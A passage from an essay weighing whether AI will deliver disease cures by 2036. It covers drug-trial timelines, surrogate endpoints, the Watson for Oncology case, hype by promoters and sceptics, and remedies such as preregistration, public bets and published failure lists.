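| 2032 | 2% | Under 0.1% |

Someone who thought the two success rates equally likely should now give the doubled rate a 43% chance instead of 50%. If there were still no approvals at the end of 2029, they should give it only 9%. Zero approvals in 2026 is therefore weak evidence against AI, and a single approval in 2027 would be weak evidence for it. Counting cures is even less informative at this stage, since most approved drugs don't cure anything.

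Each generation of drugs needs its own deadline, counted from when those drugs entered trials. A bad result in 2029 wouldn't settle what newer models can do, but if every new model reset the deadline, the wait would never end.

### More ideas than anyone can test

*AI in Science: Early Insights* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, conducted for Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. The scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, most of which they put back into research. But about 44% said that over the past two years their main bottleneck had moved to later stages, such as running experiments and collecting data, and 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown.

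Checking AI output uses up some of the time saved. Codreanu told Scientific American that 89% of scientists who save time with AI spend more than a tenth of that time checking the output, and 46% spend more than a quarter. Hall notes in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that the scientists surveyed came from online panels, which may include too many frequent AI users. They also estimated their own savings, and METR's first experiment with programmers is a reason to prefer measurements.

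A backlog grows when ideas arrive faster than researchers can test them, whether or not the ideas are good. Automating experiments could help, but James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, told Hall that researchers can automate only a limited range, mostly in chemistry. Animal experiments are much harder to automate.

Daphne Koller explains the problem in terms of scorecards, meaning feedback on whether an attempt has worked. A compiler can reject faulty code within seconds, but the scorecard for a drug is whether patients get better, and finding out can take years and cost millions. Shaywitz writes in his account of her essay that no amount of computing can make a neurodegenerative disease progress faster.

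Animals can't serve as a fast substitute for patients in every disease. deepphenotype cites a study in which the two most widely used mouse models of Alzheimer's reproduced only about 30% of the protein changes seen in patients. An AI system trained on those mice could become very good at finding treatments that cure mice but don't work in people.

### The view from Novartis

Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis and a member of Anthropic's board since April 2026, rejects the forecast by Anthropic's head that AI will cure cancer within a decade. 自由時報's *AI十年內治癒癌症太樂觀！諾華執行長：新藥研發有望從12年縮短至8年* (2026) reports that the Financial Times published his remarks on 23 November, four days after Anthropic's shares began trading.

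Narasimhan expects AI to cut the average time to develop a drug from 12 years to 8, but thinks getting there will take ten years. 赵 (2026), in *诺华CEO质疑AI业界的治癌预期 称对缩短新药研发周期过于乐观*, reports that he also hopes the share of drugs entering human trials that eventually succeed will rise from 8% to 12%. The industry would then produce 50% more drugs from the same number of candidates.

His figures also show why faster discovery isn't enough. Discovery takes 4 of the 12 years, so even if AI made it instant, a drug would still take 8 years. He thinks AI can save at most 2 years of discovery, so his forecast must rely on saving about 2 more at later stages. Companies can develop many more drugs in parallel, but that doesn't bring the first one forward by much.

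Narasimhan attributes the slow pace to how little people understand about the body. He estimates that they understand about 5% of what happens in it, though nobody could check that guess, and he thinks AI does better at programming and language because people understand those far more completely. He and Amodei disagree about how fast researchers can fill the gap, and Narasimhan thinks researchers will still need to test compounds in animals and then in people.

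### Could AI shorten the trials?

OpenAI cites an analysis in which AI tools cut the time spent on clinical trials by more than 20%, by finding suitable patients, improving trial designs and spotting failing treatments sooner. Koller's companion notes are less optimistic about the whole path from choosing a candidate to launching the drug. They divide it like this:

| Stage | Months | What AI might save |
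|---|---|---|
| Laboratory and animal work before human trials | 12 | 1.2–3 |
| Setting up and running trials | 26 | 10.4–15.6 |
| Treating and observing patients | 54 | 0 |
| Regulatory review | 16 | 0 |
| Total | 108 | 11.6–18.6, or 11–17% |

Half of the time is spent waiting to see what happens to patients. The zero in that row is an assumption, and deepphenotype acknowledges that better disease markers could shorten the wait. The two estimates are closer than they look because OpenAI's 20% applies only to the trials.

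Amodei repeated his hope of one-year trials in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel. In *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, Teslo replies that Amodei has confused a trial's chance of success with its speed. Her best example is osteoporosis, a disease that weakens bones. Researchers have an unusually good rat model for it, and 83.7% of its Phase III trials succeed, compared with 57.8% across all diseases. Yet those trials typically need 10,000 to 16,000 people and last three to five years, because fractures are rare and researchers must wait for enough of them. The trials cost $500 million to $1 billion each, and only two drugs remain in late-stage development.

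Amodei still has a point if the drugs are good enough. A standard formula for the number of deaths a trial must record, for an 80% chance of detecting a drug's effect, is

deaths needed ≈ 31.4 ÷ (ln *h*)²,

where *h* is the death rate with the drug divided by the death rate without it. A drug that cuts deaths by 30% needs about 247 deaths. One that cuts them by 80% needs about 12, so its trial could be far smaller or finish far sooner. Researchers would still have to look for rare side effects, and no one-year trial can directly show that a cancer stays away for five.

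Regulatory changes could help too, but mostly at the start of trials. The FDA's review now takes 9.9 months, down from 26.6 in 1992, so even instant approval would save less than a year. Teslo recommends Australia's system for early trials, in which an ethics committee approves most studies and the regulator only has to be notified. Industry leaders told her informally that Australian sites can start giving patients a drug in about half the time it takes in the United States.

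Narasimhan sees a more radical possibility, which is that regulators might ask for less testing if researchers could convince them that a drug's behavior in people can be predicted. But regulators would want a long record of correct predictions, and only trials can supply it. AI companies could start building this record now by publishing their predictions before each Phase II result.

### Using early results in place of late ones

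A surrogate endpoint is a measure that stands in for the outcome in a trial, such as bone density in place of fractures. Using one can shorten a trial by years, and that affects which drugs companies develop. Teslo cites a 2015 study that found the FDA had accepted short-term surrogates for about 92% of approvals in blood cancers but only about half of those in solid tumours. Blood cancers attracted 112% more private research investment.

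A surrogate can also be badly wrong. In the 1980s doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because these often came before sudden death. Debra Echt and colleagues reported in 1991 on a trial of two of these drugs in patients whose irregular heartbeats the drugs had suppressed. Of the 755 patients on the drugs, 63 died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo.

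Bone density has also failed to predict fractures reliably. In 1990 Lawrence Riggs and colleagues published a four-year trial of fluoride in 202 women with osteoporosis. Fluoride raised the density of the lower spine by 35%, but the new bone was weak. Spinal fractures did not fall significantly, and the women taking fluoride had 72 fractures elsewhere, compared with 24 on placebo. This helps explain why regulators are careful, although Teslo says the 12-year effort to qualify bone density as an endpoint took so long in large part because of scattered data, weak funding and an opaque process.

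Susan Athey, Raj Chetty, Guido Imbens and Hyunseung Kang proposed a way to combine many early measures in *The Surrogate Index* (2019). They use older data to learn how early results *S* predict a late outcome *Y*. For anyone with early results *s*, the index is

*h*(*s*) = the average of *Y* among earlier people with results *s*.

The estimated long-term effect is then the average index in the treated group minus the average in the control group.

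Suppose that 90% of past cancer patients with no tumour DNA in their blood after one year were alive after five, compared with 50% of those who still had some. In a new trial, 60% of treated patients and 40% of the control group have none after one year. The predicted five-year survival rates are

treated: 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 50% = 74%

control: 0.4 × 90% + 0.6 × 50% = 66%.

The estimated gain is 8 percentage points, and the estimate is available four years early. Athey and colleagues tested the method on a Californian job-training programme whose long-term results were already known. Employment in the first year and a half was enough to estimate the programme's effect over nine years.

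The method requires the treatment to affect the outcome only through the early measures. A drug that cleared tumour DNA but damaged the heart would break this rule. The link between early and late results must also be the same in the new trial as in the old data. Both conditions are hardest to be sure of for a drug that works in a completely new way, which is the kind people hope AI will find. The early measures are therefore better for deciding whether to keep waiting than for declaring that a disease has been cured.

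### A schedule of checks

*When Innovation Becomes Narrative*, a blog post about AI drug companies, warns that they can always present process milestones, such as finding molecules faster, as progress. The checks should therefore shift from drug candidates to results in patients as the deadline approaches. Koller's companion notes use a standard model in which Phases I, II and III take 18, 30 and 30 months, and submission to launch takes another 18. On that schedule, a cure would have to enter Phase I by November 2028 and Phase III by November 2032 to launch by November 2036.

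| End of | What to check | What a miss would mean |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | AI-discovered candidates that might cure or prevent each of the four conditions Amodei named are in human trials | At the usual pace, the missing cures will come after his deadline |
| 2030 | Across about 90 completed Phase II trials, AI-discovered drugs succeed clearly more often than the usual 29% | AI is not yet choosing drugs that work better |
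| 2032 | About four of the 75 early candidates have been approved, and potential cures for all four conditions are in Phase III | No approvals would be strong evidence against that generation of drugs; no Phase III trials would leave Amodei's promise almost out of reach |
| 2035 | AI-discovered treatments have improved survival in randomised trials | Large falls in death rates by 2036 are very unlikely to be due to new AI-discovered drugs |
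| 2036 | Cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness have become rare | The promise has failed, whatever happens later |

Ninety trials would give an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the Phase II success rate from 29% to 43%, which is the improvement AI would bring by preventing a fifth of failures. The 2036 result for cancer would come from the death-rate criterion, whose final figures are due by 2039.

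Promoters should list acceptable excuses before the first check. A war or pandemic that stops trials around the world might be one, but slow enrolment should not be, because it was a known problem when they made their promises. Anyone who misses a check and still expects success should publish a new date and their estimated odds of meeting it, and the original miss should stay on the record.

People who would rather judge AI on electricity's timetable should have to name dates too. If they allow forty years from 2022, they can reasonably discount a poor result in 2036. But they should say now what they expect by 2042, the halfway point, and how much their confidence in AI's benefits would fall if it didn't happen.

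## How does hype distort the verdict?

Setting dates in advance helps only if people count the results honestly when the dates arrive. Promoters have reasons to exaggerate the results, and sceptics have reasons to understate them. The best-known case of exaggeration in medicine is Watson for Oncology, a program IBM sold to help doctors choose cancer treatments.

### The case of Watson for Oncology

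In 2011 IBM's Watson computer beat two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and IBM then turned to cancer. From 2012, according to Science-Based Medicine, it worked with several cancer centres, including Memorial Sloan Kettering in New York, where doctors were to train Watson to interpret patients' records and identify evidence-based treatments. In 2013 MD Anderson, a cancer centre in Houston, announced a separate Watson project as part of a mission to end cancer, starting with leukaemia.

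The product did less than the publicity suggested. A doctor entered a patient's details, and Watson sorted possible treatments into "recommended", "for consideration" and "not recommended", with links to research. Casey Ross and Ike Swetlitz of the health news site STAT reported in 2017 that the rankings were based on training by Sloan Kettering doctors, not on data about how patients fared.

A year later, Ross and Swetlitz obtained internal IBM slides, which showed that the doctors had trained Watson largely on invented patients. The number of training cases ranged from 106 for ovarian cancer to 635 for lung cancer. The slides mentioned "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations". In one test case, Watson suggested giving a man with severe bleeding a drug that can cause serious bleeding. Sloan Kettering said this was only a test, and STAT found no report of harm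 to a real patient.

Most published evaluations measured how often Watson agreed with doctors. S. P. Somashekhar and colleagues, some of whom worked for IBM, reported in 2018 that it agreed with an Indian hospital's specialists on 93% of 638 breast cancer cases. That figure includes cases where Watson listed the specialists' treatment only "for consideration". In a 2019 Chinese study of 362 patients, Na Zhou and colleagues found 96% agreement for ovarian cancer but 12% for stomach cancer. Stomach cancer is much more common in China than in the United States, and Chinese doctors treat it differently.

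Even if Watson had always agreed with the doctors, that would not have shown that it helped anyone, because its advice would have changed nothing. When they disagreed, someone still had to find out whose choice was better for the patient, and IBM had published no trial that tested this when STAT investigated in 2017.

MD Anderson stopped its Watson project in 2016. A University of Texas audit found that the centre had spent $62 million and had used the system only in pilot tests, though the auditors did not judge the science. In January 2022 IBM agreed to sell much of its Watson health business, reportedly for a little over $1 billion, after spending about $4 billion on acquisitions to build it. Watson for Oncology was not on IBM's list of products in the sale.

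### How promoters inflate the count

IBM could point to the number of hospitals that had bought Watson and to high rates of agreement, but neither measured patients' health. Promoters can also inflate a verdict by calling ordinary software AI. In 2019 the investment firm MMC Ventures examined 2,830 European start-ups classed as AI companies and found no evidence that AI was important to the products of about 40% of them. Other people had often applied the label, but the companies had little reason to object, since AI start-ups raised 15–50% more per funding round than other technology firms. Drugs pose a similar problem. For example, *Number of Diseases Cured by AI* traces the origins of zasocitinib to physics-based modelling from around 2016.

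Another form of hype is announcing a drug candidate as if it were a result. In January 2020, DSP-1181 became the first AI-designed drug to enter human trials. Andrew Hopkins, whose company Exscientia had helped design it, told the BBC that AI could be creating all new drugs by the end of the decade. At the time, nobody knew whether DSP-1181 worked, and its developer later dropped it.

A success also means little without the number of attempts. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Shivalika Singh and colleagues reported that Meta had privately tested 27 versions of its models on a popular public ranking before releasing Llama 4. The ranking's organisers disputed parts of the paper. But if a company tests many versions and publishes only the best score, some of that score is luck. The same is true of medicines. If 20 useless drugs each have a 5% chance of passing a trial by luck, the chance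 that at least one passes is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

Anthropic's protein experiment is a good example of how to avoid this, because the company published all 1,320 attempts alongside the 354 successes.

Deadlines can move too. Isomorphic Labs had already postponed its first human trial by a year, and by late November 2026 it had still not given a drug to anyone. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because AI would do better than them within five years, or perhaps ten. In 2025 he told the New York Times that he had spoken too broadly and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. He may be right about the direction, but nobody can show that a forecast is wrong if it no longer has a date.

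Amodei's dates have stayed fairly steady, but the strength of his claim has changed. His 2024 essay allowed 5 to 10 years from the arrival of powerful AI, which he thought could come as early as 2026. In August 2026 he wrote that curing most disease would be possible in "~5-10 years", and in November he said "less than a decade". Counted from 2026, the first forecast ends around 2036, as do both later ones.

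### What share prices measure

On 19 August 2026 Moderna and Merck announced that intismeran, their personalised cancer vaccine, had met its main goals in a melanoma trial. By late morning Moderna's shares had risen more than 120% and Merck's about 11%, according to Associated Press' *Moderna shares surge after it says its experimental mRNA cancer treatment passed* (2026). Moderna closed up 177%, according to APA's *US-Börsen schließen höher, Moderna-Titel gewinnen 177 %* (2026). The excitement spread beyond the two companies. Tempus AI, which uses AI in precision medicine, gained 22.9% while the broad American market rose 0.17%, 24/7 Wall St. reported. Two large biotechnology funds rose about 6%, according to DeepTech's *AI治病，走到哪一步了？* (2026).

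The companies first said how large the benefit was in October, and the figures were good. Intismeran combined with Keytruda cut the risk of relapse or death by 42% compared with Keytruda alone (Gardner, 2026, *Moderna, Merck shares fall on eagerly anticipated cancer vaccine results*). After two years, 82.2% of patients who received both were alive without a recurrence, compared with 70% of those who received Keytruda alone (Reiss, 2026, *Moderna's melanoma vaccine succeeds in major trial*). That is about 12 more patients in every 100, though nobody yet knows whether the combination helps patients live longer overall.

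Moderna's shares fell by more than 25% that day, cutting its market value by about $24 billion, according to KSL's *Moderna sheds about $24 billion as cancer vaccine data triggers 'sell-the-news' retreat*. Reiss puts the fall at 18%, perhaps because the shares recovered somewhat. The price had nearly tripled while investors had no figures, then dropped when the figures met their expectations. Share prices respond to the difference between news and what investors already expected, and they track profits, which may not match the benefit to patients. They also can't be used to work out how much of this vaccine's success was due to AI, because the trial did not test that.

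Companies often sell shares before they have evidence that their products work, so early investors are paying for a forecast. BenevolentAI joined the Amsterdam stock exchange in April 2022 in a deal that valued it at up to €1.5 billion. A year later its eczema drug failed, and the company cut about half its staff.

Anthropic's wording varied within a single share sale. In their letter to investors, quoted by Constantin, the founders write that AI could "bring cures for major diseases within reach", which would be true if the cures were merely possible. In the video, Amodei spoke of "an age of miracles". The letter may be so careful because American securities law's protection against some lawsuits over wrong forecasts does not cover initial public offerings. Anyone judging Anthropic's promises later should quote both versions in full.

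### The scientists' criticism

Some of the strongest criticism of these promises comes from people who admire the technology. The Information's *Why Scientists See AI Leaders as False Prophets* opens with the cardiologist Eric Topol, a self-described "superfan" of Demis Hassabis. Topol told the publication that there is no precedent for new drugs changing everything within five or ten years, and that such talk "sets the expectations for AI too high". The media entrepreneur Huffington (2026) quotes him in her Time essay *We Need a Cure for AI Health Hype*.

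The lack of a precedent is a good reason to ask for strong evidence, but it can't settle the matter, because Amodei's argument is that AI is unprecedented. Transformer gives a more specific reason for doubt. AlphaFold learned from structures that biologists had already collected, but there is no comparable "Cancer Data Bank", and some of the data researchers need can only be gathered as people age.

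Huffington herself argues that human nature stands in the way of cures. She cites an estimate that 80% of chronic disease and premature death comes from how people live, including what they eat and how they sleep. This is a strong argument for prevention but a weak one against cures, because the cause of a disease doesn't determine what can treat it. Surgeons can remove a lung tumour caused by smoking, and statins lower the risk of heart attacks in people with poor diets. Huffington makes a stronger argument when she quotes Catherine Young, a fellow at Harvard's school of public health, who points out that cancer is more than 200 diseases. One breakthrough is therefore unlikely to end them all.

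### How sceptics deflate the count

A definition can be so strict that almost nothing could have met it by now. *Number of Diseases Cured by AI* counts 1,452 days since ChatGPT's launch, all "at zero". Clinical development typically takes 8.3 years, or about 3,000 days, so a drug that entered trials the day ChatGPT launched would be less than halfway through. The page also lists only one AI-discovered drug as having reached Phase III, because its definition excludes zasocitinib. The count of zero is accurate, but the running clock beside it suggests a failure that the dates don't support.

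Sceptics can also treat "not yet" as "never". Amprazis (2026), in *Τελικά η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη θα θεραπεύσει τον καρκίνο;*, a Greek summary of The Information's report, gives AlphaFold as an example of a huge achievement that has not led to a cure. Its predictions became freely available in 2021, and five years is too short a time to judge whether they will eventually help to produce one. Someone who concluded from Watson in 2018 that AI had nothing to offer cancer patients would have made the same mistake and missed the Swedish mammography trial. Topol (2026), in *The Future of AI-Facilitated Medicine*, calls better reading of medical images AI's most significant contribution to medicine so far, and notes that randomised trials support it.

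Small gains are easy to ignore even when they add up. Suppose ten AI tools each cut cancer deaths by 2%, independently of one another. Together they would cut them by

1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 18%,

or about 115,000 of the 626,140 deaths expected in the United States in 2026. None of the ten would be a cure, and few would make the news. Promoters can abuse this argument too, by adding up gains that nobody has measured. The Argument suggests that catching cancers earlier would bring us well on the way to a cure, since nearly everyone with localised breast cancer survives five years, compared with about a third of those whose cancer has spread. But survival after diagnosis can rise without anyone living longer, so early detection should count only if fewer people die.

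Finally, people can treat their irritation with a slogan as evidence. In *Eli Lilly CEO becomes latest to push back*, the cognitive scientist Marcus (2026) reproduces posts comparing Amodei with Elizabeth Holmes, who went to prison for deceiving investors in her blood-testing company. Holmes lied about what her machines could already do, whereas Amodei made a forecast, which can be wildly optimistic without being fraudulent. Marcus is probably right that ending cancer will take more than a decade, but the popularity of the Holmes comparison isn't evidence for that.

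### Sceptics have interests too

Promoters' incentives are obvious, but many critics also gain from a particular verdict. Slate (2024) reported that in July 2024 Huffington and Sam Altman announced a joint investment in an AI health coach. An essay arguing that habits matter more than drugs benefits someone who sells advice about habits. Marcus has built a large following as a critic of AI companies. The physician Emilia Javorsky argues in Your Undivided Attention's *AI and Cancer* that companies use a false promise of cures to justify their race to build superintelligence. She works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to slow that race and would find it harder to make its case if the promise were true.

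None of this makes the critics wrong, any more than owning shares makes Amodei wrong. But statements that go against the speaker's interest deserve extra weight. For example, *Tech giants see a cure for cancer in AI* (Angelo, 2026) also reports that Eli Lilly's chief executive, David Ricks, expressed doubt about AI in biology. He had good reason to praise the technology, because two months earlier Lilly and the chipmaker Nvidia had announced that they would spend up to $1 billion on an AI laboratory for drug discovery.

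### Do the remedies work?

**Registering criteria in advance** has the best evidence behind it. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015) studied large heart-disease trials funded by the American government. They found a significant benefit in 17 of the 30 trials published before 2000, but in only 2 of the 25 published later, when researchers had to register their main outcome beforehand. Registration may not explain the whole drop, since ordinary care had also improved, leaving less room for new treatments to help.

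Someone also has to check that reported results match the registered plan. Ben Goldacre and colleagues (2019) compared 67 trials in five leading medical journals with their registered plans and found that 58 had misreported their outcomes badly enough to need a correction. The researchers sent letters to the journals, which published fewer than half of them. An AI company could just as easily register one milestone and later report another.

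**Independent adjudicators** matter most when the judgement is subjective. Asbjørn Hróbjartsson and colleagues (2012) found 21 trials in which some assessors knew which treatment each patient had received and others did not. On average, the assessors who knew the treatment exaggerated its effect, measured as an odds ratio, by 36%. This supports hiding information from judges, but only indirectly supports choosing judges with no stake in the result. A panel with no stake could decide whether AI discovered a drug by reading the laboratory records with the company's name removed, although a famous drug would be hard to disguise.

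**Public bets** force opponents to agree on wording. Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, announced one at the end of 2024. It lists ten tasks, including writing legal briefs without invented cases and producing 10,000 lines of bug-free code. If AI can do at least eight by the end of 2027, as judged by a panel, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses. At those stakes, the bet favours Brundage only if his chance of winning is above

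20,000 ÷ (20,000 + 2,000) ≈ 91%.

The bet is still open. Three of the ten tasks require Pulitzer-caliber books, Oscar-caliber screenplays and Nobel-caliber scientific discoveries, and Brundage can't win without completing at least one of them. The judges may have to decide whether AI's solution of a Millennium Prize Problem counts as a "Nobel-caliber" discovery, even though mathematics has no Nobel Prize. None of the tasks is about patients' health, so even a clear result would not settle the argument over cures.

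There is little evidence that bets change minds. In 1980 the economist Julian Simon bet the biologist Paul Ehrlich and two colleagues that the inflation-adjusted prices of five metals would fall over ten years. Simon won, and Ehrlich kept his view that growing populations would run short of resources. Katherine Kiel and colleagues later calculated that Ehrlich would have won in most ten-year periods since 1900. Someone can therefore win a single bet by luck, and opponents would learn more from a series of bets on different diseases and dates.

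**Published lists of failures** correct for hidden attempts. Erick Turner and colleagues (2008) compared journal articles about 12 antidepressants with the complete set of trials that companies had submitted to the FDA. In the journals, 94% of the trials looked positive, but only 51% of those in the FDA's files were. When Turner and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2022 with newer antidepressants, they found that journals had openly reported about half of the negative trials, up from roughly a tenth. Between the two studies, American law had begun to require companies to post trial results, though the 2022 study can't prove that this caused the improvement.

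Trial registers already include many failed AI-discovered drugs, but not the candidates that companies abandon in the laboratory. If developers listed every AI-designed candidate when they first made it, and later recorded why they dropped any of them, outsiders could calculate a success rate that isn't skewed by selective reporting. Companies would resist, because competitors could see which targets they were pursuing. Publishing the list after two or three years would make it less useful to competitors, and outsiders could still judge progress much sooner than if they waited for a cure.
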